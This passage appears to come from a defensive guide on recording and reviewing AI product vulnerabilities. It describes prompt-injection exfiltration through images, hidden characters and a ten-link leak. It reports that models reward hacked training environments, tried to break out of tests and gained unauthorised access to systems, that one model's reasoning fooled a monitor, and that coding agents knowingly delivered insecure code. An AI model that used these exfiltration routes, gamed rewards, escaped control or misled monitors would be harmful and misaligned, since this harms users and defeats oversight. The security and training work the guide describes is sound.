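An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta borrowed the form of the rule from the developers of the Chromium browser. Their 2019 version limits code to at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted by Willison, 2025).

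Meta's example is an email agent, which could drop any one of the properties. To remove A, the agent could read only messages from trusted senders. To remove B, it could run in a test environment with no real mailbox, which is safe but of little use for answering email. To restrict C, it could send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first option has a weakness that Meta doesn't discuss, which is that a trusted sender may forward a hostile message or have their account taken over by an attacker.

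Willison liked the rule but soon found a problem, which he describes in his series *Prompt injection*. Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", yet an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Meta changed "safe" to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, also replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. This answers Willison's objection, but the reviewer now has to decide which systems count as sensitive, and two reviewers may well disagree. For example, it isn't obvious whether an agent that posts public comments in a company's name has property B.

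Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent that meets or approaches this standard.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
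| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads any outside text | Alter the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the hostile document itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads outside text. Ordinary software handles the results, so the planner never reads them | Tamper with whatever the reading model writes |
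| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the outside text | Alter the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Attack through text that the system hasn't deleted |

Suppose a user asks for today's schedule to be sent to a manager. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to reading the calendar and writing only to the manager's address. A hostile calendar invitation can't add another recipient, but it can change what the manager reads. The protection is much weaker when the user is replying to the attacker, because the plan already sends a message to the attacker's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden instructions could make the assistant search for sensitive information and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters.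 The user can't see these characters, so asking the user to approve the draft may not help. The dual-LLM pattern still lets the attacker influence the draft.

All six patterns work by preventing the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. The researchers think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the planned feature has to be general.

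A design review needs the record as well as these rules. Nearly any useful email assistant has all three parts of the trifecta, so the rule alone wouldn't have led Copilot's designers to check which approved hosts forward requests. The rules help most when a feature is so new that nobody has recorded an attack on anything like it.

### A worked review

Suppose the invented company's email team had held a review before building its assistant. The team plans a window where users ask about their email and see formatted answers with headings, links and images. The assistant drafts replies, and the user sends them. It also archives messages it classifies as unimportant. It has no long-term memory.

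The designer answers "yes" to untrusted text and private data, and "no" to the other three questions. The reviewer disputes two of the "no" answers. Formatted replies can load images, so information can leave without anyone sending an email. Automatic archiving is an action taken without approval, and an attacker could use it to hide a security warning. With these corrections, the feature has four of the five properties, all except memory.

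The search then returns five patterns, some from the company's own products and some from published work.

| Recorded weakness | Reviewer's question | Answer | Design change | Attached test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image leak in the document chatbot | Can the window load an image from an address that the model determined? | Yes | Use the document team's display component, which never loads outside images | Pass in image code, whole and in pieces, and fail if a recording server receives a request |
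| Approved host that forwards requests | Will any approved host fetch or store what it receives? | Yes, the company's image-resizing service | Remove that service from the approved list | Try to reach the recording server through every approved host |
| Hidden characters in outgoing text | Can a draft contain text that the user can't see? | Yes | Remove non-printing characters before showing the draft | Hide a code word in a draft and check that it is gone |
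| Action that hides information | Can one email cause the assistant to hide another? | Yes | Suggest messages to archive and wait for a click | Request archiving without a click and check that nothing moves |
| Editable conversation history | Can the user's device alter earlier messages? | Yes | Keep the history on the server | Submit an altered history and check that the server ignores it |

All five tests check code. The team also needs behaviour tests, for instance to measure how often a hostile email changes the content of a summary, because none of the five design changes prevents that. A stranger's message might still cause the assistant to tell the user that an invoice is genuine.

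Clickable links remain a problem because the model could write a link with private text in its address, and a user might click it. The reviewer suggests removing links, as Google apparently did in Generative AI Studio. The designer objects that people use email to confirm bookings and open shared files, and would stop using an assistant that couldn't show them where to click. They agree that the window will show a link only if exactly the same address appears in one of the user's emails, so the model can no longer write private text into an address.

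This leaves a smaller leak. An attacker could send an email containing ten links, one for each digit, and have the model choose which to display. Each click would reveal one digit, so a six-digit security code would take six clicks. The company decides to accept that risk, and the entry reads:

> **Accepted risk:** An attacker may use a hostile email to learn small amounts of private information from which links the assistant chooses.
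> **Reason:** Each disclosure requires a click, and users need links.
> **Owner:** Head of the email product.
> **Approved by:** Head of security.
> **Expires:** March 31, 2027.
> **Reopen early if:** the window opens or previews links automatically, or anyone demonstrates the attack with fewer clicks.

The expiry date matters because the conditions behind a decision change while the decision stays on file. On March 31 the head of the email product has to show current test results and ask for a renewal. If nobody renews the decision, the product should lose its links until someone does, because a reminder alone is easy to postpone for another year. The approver should be someone who doesn't have to meet the launch date, and so should anyone who approves a release despite a failed test.

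The company may also need to tell users. In November 2025 researchers at PromptArmor showed that a web page containing instructions in one-pixel type could make Google's programming tool Antigravity steal credentials. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports that Google had publicly listed data theft through prompt injection among the tool's known issues. Such a notice lets users decide what to connect to the tool. The company still needs an internal owner for the flaw, since most users can do little about it beyond avoiding the tool.

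Finally, the reviewer records which version of the design the decision covers and notes the vulnerability patterns that would apply if the design gained one more property. If the team later adds memory, for example, the entry on ChatGPT's memory will already be listed as a reason for another review.

### Reviewers' memory or shared components

The review of the email assistant depended on a reviewer noticing that formatted text can load images. A company could instead make its safe display component the only way to show a model's answer. The designer would then get the fix without knowing about the leak.

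The best published evidence for this approach comes from Google's work on cross-site scripting (XSS), an old flaw in which a web page treats an attacker's text as code and runs it in another user's browser. Developers used to learn complicated rules for cleaning text before putting it on a page. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a 2024 article on Google's experience, argues that neither this training nor later bug-hunting proved effective. A large application may have hundreds of places where someone could forget a rule, and a single mistake can compromise the whole application. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Bangert, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about code inspection and testing, and describes how Google replaced risky functions with safe ones across the company.

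The method is easiest to see with databases, where attackers used a related trick to slip commands into queries. Google's internal database library accepts a query only as a special type, TrustedSqlString, which developers have to assemble from trusted pieces such as fixed text in the program. There is no function for adding arbitrary text, so a developer who tries to paste a stranger's words into a query gets an error before the program can run.

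Google says it once found tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application like Gmail. *Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) reports that hundreds of complex applications built on Google's safe framework have together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. The security team maintains all 21 of the framework's protections and can usually add a new one without any work from the product teams. Google also shortened the review process by automating launch reviews for products built on safe frameworks.

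These figures come from Google and count reports of flaws rather than the flaws themselves. Bug hunters may also have moved on to easier targets. But XSS reports fell across Google while the number of applications and the rewards for reporting flaws grew, so a lack of interest is an unlikely explanation for the decline. The method works less well for existing products. Google exempted some old components that it hadn't yet converted, and these account for some of the remaining XSS risk.

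For AI products, the equivalent of TrustedSqlString would be a display function that accepts only text from the safe component. Code that displays a model's raw answer would then fail to build. This restriction is needed because a team in a hurry may otherwise write its own component. The company also needs a version of the safe component for each platform, or it will leave the same gap that ChatGPT's mobile apps had.

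A flaw in a shared component would expose every product that uses it, although one repair would also fix them all. Some products, such as a shopping assistant that shows pictures from many shops, have a good reason to need an exception. Each exception should be treated as an accepted risk with an owner and an expiry date, or exceptions will gradually become the norm.

A design change is a good candidate for a component when reviewers ask for it a second or third time. It probably isn't worth building one for a pattern that has appeared once in one product. Reviewers can use the record to count the requests and the products that would benefit. Besides the display component, likely candidates include a server-side store for conversation history and a gateway that makes tools wait for approval.

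The approach has a limit that didn't apply to Google's XSS work. A database has a formal language for commands, so software can separate commands from data. Language models receive instructions and documents as one sequence of text, and nobody has a type that guarantees a sentence contains no instruction. A component can prevent an injected instruction from loading an image but not from distorting a summary. It also can't rule out most jailbreaks, biased pictures, bad medical advice or sycophancy, where the harm is in the answer itself. Nor can it stop an agent from misusing an action it legitimately needs. Reviewers who no longer have to ask about image addresses should have more time for these problems.

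### Warnings that reviewers overruled

In two published cases, reviewers had a warning and decided against it. One was OpenAI's review before the GPT-4o update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned with its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it went with the automated tests and user results over the expert testers' impressions.

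OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but none of this had become part of the launch process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly prohibited sycophancy. In the terms of a vulnerability record, OpenAI had a known pattern and a written condition, but it had no test and no question for the reviewer.

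After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on indirect evidence or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. OpenAI published these plans four days after it began the rollback, so its account contains no evidence on how well they worked.

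The new policy is hard to apply because experienced testers often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would rarely release anything. One compromise is to write down each doubt before the decision and require whoever approves the launch to answer it. This adds only a paragraph of writing when a doubt turns out to be harmless. If OpenAI had followed this process, someone would have had to explain why "slightly off" was acceptable, and might have asked the testers for examples.

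Anthropic's case concerns training environments, the automatically scored tasks on which a model practises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring of that year the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each flag. Some environments allowed reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task. Anthropic had also discovered the leaks that exposed models' reasoning to the scorer.

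In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, introduced a specification that every environment and reward must follow, and asked owners to test and repair their environments. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before anyone could use it in training again. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

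Finding so many faults suggests that the earlier reviews had missed a lot, but there is no comparable figure from before the freeze. To see what faulty environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had hacked or could have hacked. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment explains why Anthropic was willing to stop work for a month, but it used a concentrated set of bad environments, so it doesn't measure the harm from a few that slip through.

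Under the new process, reviewers still sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, which left the faulty environment in training longer than it should have been. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, and hopes to make warnings more precise by working with the environments' owners. It doesn't say how many correct warnings reviewers dismissed.

Dismissing a warning means accepting a risk, so it should be documented like any other accepted risk. The reviewer should give a reason that somebody else could check, and a second person should re-examine a random sample of dismissals each month. From even a small sample, the company could learn whether reviewers are careless or the detector raises too many false alarms. These problems need opposite remedies, since stricter reviewers won't help much if 19 out of 20 flags are wrong.

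In its overhaul, Anthropic reviewed its training environments thoroughly, but its monitoring largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The three incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, happened in an outside organisation's test environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. A company should occasionally check which systems never come up for review.

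### Language models as review assistants

A language model could read the designer's submission, search the record and suggest entries that the reviewer has overlooked. This could help because the same weakness can be described in many ways. For example, a model might connect "shows a preview of each attachment" with an entry about image addresses, which a keyword search would miss.

The useful measurements are the assistant's hit rate (the share of applicable entries it finds) and its false-alarm rate (the share of inapplicable entries it suggests). If a record has 400 entries and eight apply to a new feature, an assistant with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would find about seven of the eight, but would also suggest about 20 that don't apply. Nearly three-quarters of its suggestions would be wrong. If its misses are independent, it would find all eight only 43% of the time.

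Anthropic's automated monitors provide some evidence that software can detect faults that people then let through. But the monitors inspected training environments, not a record of past failures, and Anthropic's account doesn't include their hit rate or false-alarm rate. This is therefore weak evidence for letting a model select the entries relevant to a new product's review.

To test an assistant, a company can use its old design documents, some for products later found to have a weakness and some for products with no known weakness. It first removes everything written after the original review. The assistant and experienced reviewers then each search the record as it stood on the date of that review, and the company compares their results. The designs should be private, because a model may have been trained on reports of public flaws. If it was trained on reports of EchoLeak, for example,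 it could identify the flaw in Copilot's design from those reports without analyzing the design.

The safest first job for an assistant is probably to check the five property answers. It can point to a sentence in the design that contradicts a "no", and the reviewer can verify this in a few seconds. Ordinary software then selects the entries using the subset rule, which gives the same result every time.

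An assistant that reads the record also needs its own review. Many entries contain the full text of a working attack, and some of that text came from strangers. An attacker could submit a report with a line telling the assistant that no other product is affected. The assistant also has access to private designs and unfixed flaws, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't be able to send anything out or change the record without a person's approval. It can suggest additions to the reviewer's list, but it shouldn't be able to remove entries the subset rule selected.

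## Using the record to train new staff and coding agents

People make many decisions outside design review that can bring back an old flaw. Someone shortens a prompt, or gives a video component network access so that it can download subtitles, and sees no reason to submit the change for review. People who joined after the original fix have no memory of it, and neither do AI coding agents.

### What newcomers should be able to recognise

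An engineer should be able to point out on a diagram where strangers' text or files come in and what could carry data out. Engineers also need to recognise existing fixes in code they are about to change, which is harder because a fix often looks like a pointless restriction.

Product managers and support staff often write prompts without any security training. Their training can leave out how Markdown works, but it needs to teach them that an odd sentence in a prompt may be part of a defence, and that "Never reveal customer data" is a request to the model, not a permission setting. They should also learn to notice when their own proposals would expose the model to text written by strangers.

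Reviewers have to recognise an old pattern in a product that uses new names and technology, and know which "no" answers to doubt. They also read test results, so they should know that a few clean runs prove little.

### Reading and re-enacting incidents

The best-documented example of this kind of training comes from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running. *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* recommends starting newcomers on postmortems, which are blame-free accounts of outages and their causes, and writing them for engineers the company hasn't hired yet. Some teams hold reading clubs where everyone reads a postmortem in advance and discusses it with its author.

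An entry in a vulnerability record is usually too short to train new staff or coding agents well, because it gives the cause but leaves out the false leads. A company could pick a few patterns that have already recurred and ask the people involved to write a longer account of each.

Google also re-enacts outages in an exercise called the "Wheel of Misfortune". A game master prepares a scenario, often a real outage that newer staff missed and older staff have forgotten, and has two people act as the responders. They say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. The exercise lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the rest of the team watches.

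An outage sets off an alarm, but a leak may not, so a training scenario for an AI vulnerability could start with a vague message from a customer, such as "Your assistant showed me a broken picture." The newcomer then has to decide whether the message matters, what evidence to save before it disappears, and which other products to check.

Google's search team also asks new members to update one or two of the most outdated sections of its training checklist, and an expert checks the result. A newcomer could update an old entry in the vulnerability record the same way, by rerunning its test and finding out whether its named owner still works at the organization. Google recommends these methods from experience and gives no figures on their effects.

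A company can use public courses to teach general knowledge of attacks. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* has ten episodes, with demonstrations and labs, covering direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks spread over several turns, and automated testing with PyRIT. *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*, by Minnich, Lopez and Pouliot, makes the lab challenges available to anyone. The challenges come from a course at the Black Hat security conference. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* is advertised as showing attendees real vulnerabilities from Microsoft products.

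Only one of the ten episodes is mainly about defence. The series would suit a new tester or engineer, and a product manager could stop after the fourth episode. It can't teach anyone which conditions have to stay true in their own company's products.

### A worked exercise

Trainers can turn an old finding into a design document with the fix removed. Microsoft's case of the video application with the outdated FFmpeg component works well, because the flaw isn't in the model. The document might read:

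> **Clip Notes, draft design.** Customers upload a video and get a written summary. A media service opens the file with FFmpeg and extracts frames and sound, which the model summarises. The media service runs on our internal network so it can save the results. If a file won't open, the customer sees the full error message, which should reduce support requests.

The newcomer gets half an hour to answer a neutral question: "What could a hostile customer do with this, and what would you change?" Many will probably look at the model first and suggest that someone could hide instructions in the video frames. That risk is real, so the trainer should accept the answer and then ask what else is there. If the newcomer is stuck, the trainer can ask which component opens a stranger's file, and then what that component can connect to.

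The trainer then reveals the entry. An m3u8 file is a playlist of addresses where a player can find the pieces of a video, so a program that opens one may send requests wherever the customer chooses, including to internal systems. The customer can learn what the program found there from the detailed error message. The entry also gives both repairs, which are upgrading FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

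Trainees then review two more designs. In the first, a support chatbot shows a preview of any link a customer pastes, and a small service on the internal network fetches the page. This design has the same weakness, even though it involves no video, upload or FFmpeg. The second is another video tool, but it runs a current version of FFmpeg in an isolated environment without network access. Someone who has only learned to distrust FFmpeg will miss the weakness in the first design and wrongly object to the second.

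The original design is a weak test because people can pass it from memory. Colleagues talk about the exercise, and Microsoft has published the case, so a search might turn it up. The variant removes the familiar details but keeps the condition, so the newcomer has to understand why the attack worked. The safe design tests whether the reviewer objects when nothing is wrong. A reviewer who objected to everything would find every flaw but be of little use, so trainers should count false alarms as well as misses.

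### Does security training change behaviour?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of whether reading AI vulnerability entries leads people to design safer products. The better evidence is about a different task, recognising phishing emails, and is fairly discouraging.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months and gave immediate training to some of the employees who fell for them. The failure rate was less than two percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

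The effects of training also fade. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) tested staff at a German public office at different intervals after training. Staff were still better at telling phishing from genuine email after four months, but the improvement was no longer significant after six.

The phishing results may not carry over to design review, because people judge an email in seconds while thinking about something else, whereas a reviewer has a diagram, a list of questions and an hour. But Google found that even for trained engineers writing code, teaching the rules for avoiding cross-site scripting hadn't worked well. It would be unwise to rely on training for anything a shared component can enforce. A refresher twice a year, with a new variant each time, is a reasonable guess based on the phishing results.

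A company could run a small trial by giving half its newcomers the exercise when they join and the other half three months later. Just before the second group's session, both groups would review the same unfamiliar designs. Small groups would make the result uncertain. If nine of ten trained newcomers found a flaw and five of ten untrained ones did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. Having each person review several designs would help, as would combining results from several years.

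### How the record reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a codebase, edit files and run tests. It normally starts each session without information from the previous one, unless something adds that history to the model's input.

Developers can give a coding agent the record in an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the tool loads at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files and found security instructions in only 14.8%. Another way is retrieval, where the file holds a short index and the agent selects relevant entries to open. Ordinary software could also choose the entries and add them to the task.

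In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without such help. They showed three coding agents the security tests that the agents' working but insecure Python code had failed, and the agents repaired 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, on other tasks prone to the same type of weakness, the agents introduced it again 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

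No agent saved the lesson unprompted. When the researchers asked for a note, the note cut recurrence on variants of the same problem from 36.7% to about 14%, but had no clear effect on different problems with the same weakness. Nearly half the notes tied the lesson to the original task's own functions or fields. An entry in the record that is written this narrowly is useless to another team for the same reason.

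The researchers also tried adding written guidance to the later tasks:

| Guidance | How often the weakness appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles, chosen by hand | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, reworded for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions for this particular task | 6.9% |

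The first three kinds of guidance had no measurable effect. The row for hand-picked principles is the most informative because it shows that even perfect retrieval doesn't help much if the retrieved text is too general. Task-specific instructions worked best, but someone has to know the flaw in advance to write them. The reworded principle is close in detail to the mid-level attack patterns that suit design review. These results come from 14 sequences of short exercises, and all three agents ran on one open model, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

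Guo and colleagues then built a system that rewrites the principles after each failure and keeps a change only if repeated runs support it. With the resulting library, recurrence fell to 11.5%. Some of the learned rules were too broad. One was to fill in templates with a particular Python function, which broke web templates that used double braces. When the agent opened that rule, 72% of runs failed their ordinary tests, compared with 33% of other runs.

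### Results in real projects

The gains disappeared when Guo and colleagues tested the agent on writing features for existing software projects. With or without a library, only 10.5% to 13.5% of the agent's working code was secure. They examined 30 tasks where the code worked but was insecure. The agent never opened the library on ten of them, and on most of the rest it read the library once and didn't return to it after it started editing. About half the tasks also required knowledge of how the particular project enforced security, which general principles couldn't supply. A company's own record could contain that knowledge, but the experiment didn't test one.

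Warning a coding agent about a specific weakness isn't enough to make its code secure either. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), an agent received a warning naming the exact type of weakness each task was prone to. The share of its solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked at all fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. The agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, which is now well behind the best models.

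The most encouraging result comes from Andročec (2026), *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, who had two agents build 100 new web applications each, with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph cut scanner findings per application by about a third with both agents. It also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications declared, partly because the agents added login systems to applications that had no users. Nobody confirmed that the findings were exploitable, so this is weaker evidence than a failed attack. The paragraph may have done better than the one-line reminder in Guo and colleagues' study because it named concrete measures, such as particular ways of hashing passwords, but Andročec's models were also stronger.

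Existing code may influence a coding agent more than any instruction. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. After fixing a flaw, engineers should search the codebase for other copies of it, because the next agent may copy one.

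Coding agents often wrote vulnerable code even though they could recognize the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that in 90 of 434 runs that produced a flaw, the agent had mentioned the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. A separate review step after the code is written would make some use of this ability.

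Instruction files don't seem to make agents better at ordinary work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents and found no significant change in how many tasks they completed. Files written by models raised costs by 20% or more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no file, a file that was always loaded, and pages the agent could open when needed. Success rates hardly differed over 288 runs, though with at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

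Neither study measured security, so neither shows that a file of past vulnerabilities is useless. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed specific instructions. The agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a context file kept as a list of known failure modes, but it draws on one author's experience and doesn't measure the file's effect.

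For an agent, the FFmpeg entry could shrink to four lines:

Any service that opens a file or address supplied by a customer must be unable to reach the internal network, but it may still return its output to the service that called it. New staff and coding agents must run the internal-address test before finishing work on such a service.

The first three lines follow the form that Guo and colleagues used for their principles. The third is meant to stop the agent from making security changes that break the service. Before adopting such a file, the company should run a sample of tasks with and without it and check both security and ordinary function. The company also has to control who can edit the file, since the agent will treat the text as instructions. The build system should also run the internal-address test on every change, in case the agent never opens the entry.

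## Who may see the record and what is shared outside

Training exercises and instruction files spread knowledge of past failures through a company, but that knowledge would also help an attacker. This matters most when a fix is partial, as OpenAI's first fix for the ChatGPT image leak was, because a reviewer needs to know what the fix still lets through and an attacker could exploit the same information.

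Companies publish little about who can read their internal records, so the arrangement below is a recommendation.

### Three levels of access

It is better to divide each entry by field than to lock or open it as a whole.

| Level | Contents | Readers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Attack pattern, condition that must stay true, review question, recommended component, owner | All staff | Anyone who steals a staff account learns which weaknesses to look for |
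| Restricted | Working attack inputs, exact steps, details of what a partial fix misses | Red team, reviewers, engineers on the affected product | Other teams have to ask before trying the attack on their own product, and some won't bother |
| Separate | Material that is dangerous in itself, such as a jailbreak together with the weapons advice it produced | A few named people, on a separate system | Few people can spot duplicates or recognise the weakness elsewhere |

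The invented company had accepted the risk that an attacker could learn a security code from which links its email assistant showed. The open part of that entry might read, "The choice of links can reveal private information. Do not open or preview links automatically." The company would restrict access to the hostile email with its ten links. A colleague planning link previews could then find the entry in a search and know to ask for a review. If the company had locked the whole entry, the search would have returned nothing.

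A capable attacker could probably work out the ten-link email from the open sentence, so the restriction mainly delays attackers. If a researcher has already published the attack, it doesn't delay them. Restrictions should therefore have an end date, after which the material becomes open unless someone gives a reason to renew the restriction.

Engineers can still run a restricted test without reading the attack, because the build system can report which condition failed. Debugging is slower, since the engineer knows that an image loaded but not which wording caused it. Hiding the wording is an advantage for held-out test cases.

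A separate access level is most justified for records about biological and cyber weapons. The *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, describes plans to share safety resources that are too sensitive to publish. Some of that material is also too sensitive to open to everyone at a company with thousands of staff accounts.

Software can also read the record. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, lists AI models with access to sensitive resources among possible "insider threats". Coding agents should normally get only the open text. The company should also log who opens restricted entries and raise an alarm if one account opens many of them.

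### Attacks on the record

A review assistant that follows hostile instructions in an entry might miss a relevant weakness. A coding agent that follows them could do more damage because it can edit the product.

Text from an outsider can do harm even if it contains no instructions to an AI. Suppose an outsider reports a real image leak and suggests loading images through a free service that "removes private data", which the outsider runs. If an employee copies the suggestion into the entry's fix field, reviewers and coding agents may recommend it for years. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it, because the suggestion is a false claim rather than a command.

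Anthropic has seen a model accept false statements in this way. It uses some models as monitors, which look for dangerous behaviour in other models' reasoning. Anthropic tested whether these monitors would have caught an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public website, and reports that one type would have missed it because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the website was simulated. Nobody had planted that reasoning to fool the monitor, so someone who wrote a false entry on purpose could presumably do at least as well.

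Several safeguards would help:

- Keep the attacker's exact words in a separate file that the test system can load but the review assistant cannot. The entry itself contains a description written by an employee.
- Mark who supplied each statement and whether anyone at the company has checked it. An outsider's proposed fix stays "unverified" until an engineer has tested it.
- Require a second person to approve any edit that weakens a defence, such as deleting a condition or adding an approved host, and keep the old version.
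- Put a dummy entry with a harmless planted instruction into a copy of the record, then check over many runs whether the assistant's advice changes.

Rewriting each attack takes time, and the company still has to keep the original for testing.

### Legal exposure and candid writing

An entry is also evidence of what the company knew. The accepted-risk entry for the email assistant names the executives who knew that an attacker could extract a security code and released the product anyway. A customer who lost money to such an attack would want to use that entry in court. The company's lawyers will expect this and may ask for vaguer wording or no entry.

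Regulators may also want to read the record. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments let the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems, inspect a company's premises, copy its records and question staff about them. The office can also order the company to keep documents.

The lawyers' concern is legitimate, but an entry that reads "We addressed an issue with image handling" is useless to the next team. A reasonable compromise is to limit the record to facts, conditions and tests, and leave legal fault to the lawyers' advice. "The window loaded an image from an address the model wrote" helps a designer, and adding "We were negligent" wouldn't make it more useful. Lawyers can often keep their advice confidential, but a record that engineers use every day is less likely to be protected, so its authors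 should assume that a court may read it.

Engineers may also leave things out because they fear blame. Aviation and medicine developed blameless reporting because the person who made a mistake often knows most about how it happened, and will keep quiet if honesty leads to punishment. Software companies later adopted the practice for outages. A blameless account explains why an action seemed sensible at the time and what allowed it to cause harm.

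The usual objection to blameless reports is that if a report names no one, no one may be responsible for the repair. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's reasoning leaks recurred because nobody had the job of checking every training task. A blameless report could describe the checks as insufficient without anyone being given that job.

The entry needs the name of the person who will check connections from now on, but not the name of the engineer who left one open. Accepted risks also need a named approver, because accepting a risk is a decision rather than a mistake. One drawback is that managers who don't want their names on a risk may avoid documenting it. Deliberate misconduct belongs in a disciplinary process with separate files.

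### Reporting to authorities

Most entries will never leave the company, but some incidents must be reported by law. Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to report incidents involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights.

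CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models is voluntary. However, the AI Act itself requires these developers to report serious incidents. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act create similar duties for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

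| Rule | Deadline for the report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | Formally in force since August 2, 2026, but the high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| EU code of practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Underlying duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
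| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, which requires incident reporting, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until the high-risk rules apply, the reporting duty seems to cover no systems. This is an inference from the two texts, though the law firm Pinsent Masons also lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, some reports will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these include reports on systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

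Few of the failures in a vulnerability record would meet any of these thresholds. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and an ordinary email assistant isn't usually a high-risk system. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

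A company that recorded only reportable incidents would therefore learn very little. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes reporting, which informs an authority about a particular event, from voluntary sharing, which is better suited to near misses. It warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions of what must be reported, but the distinction is still useful.

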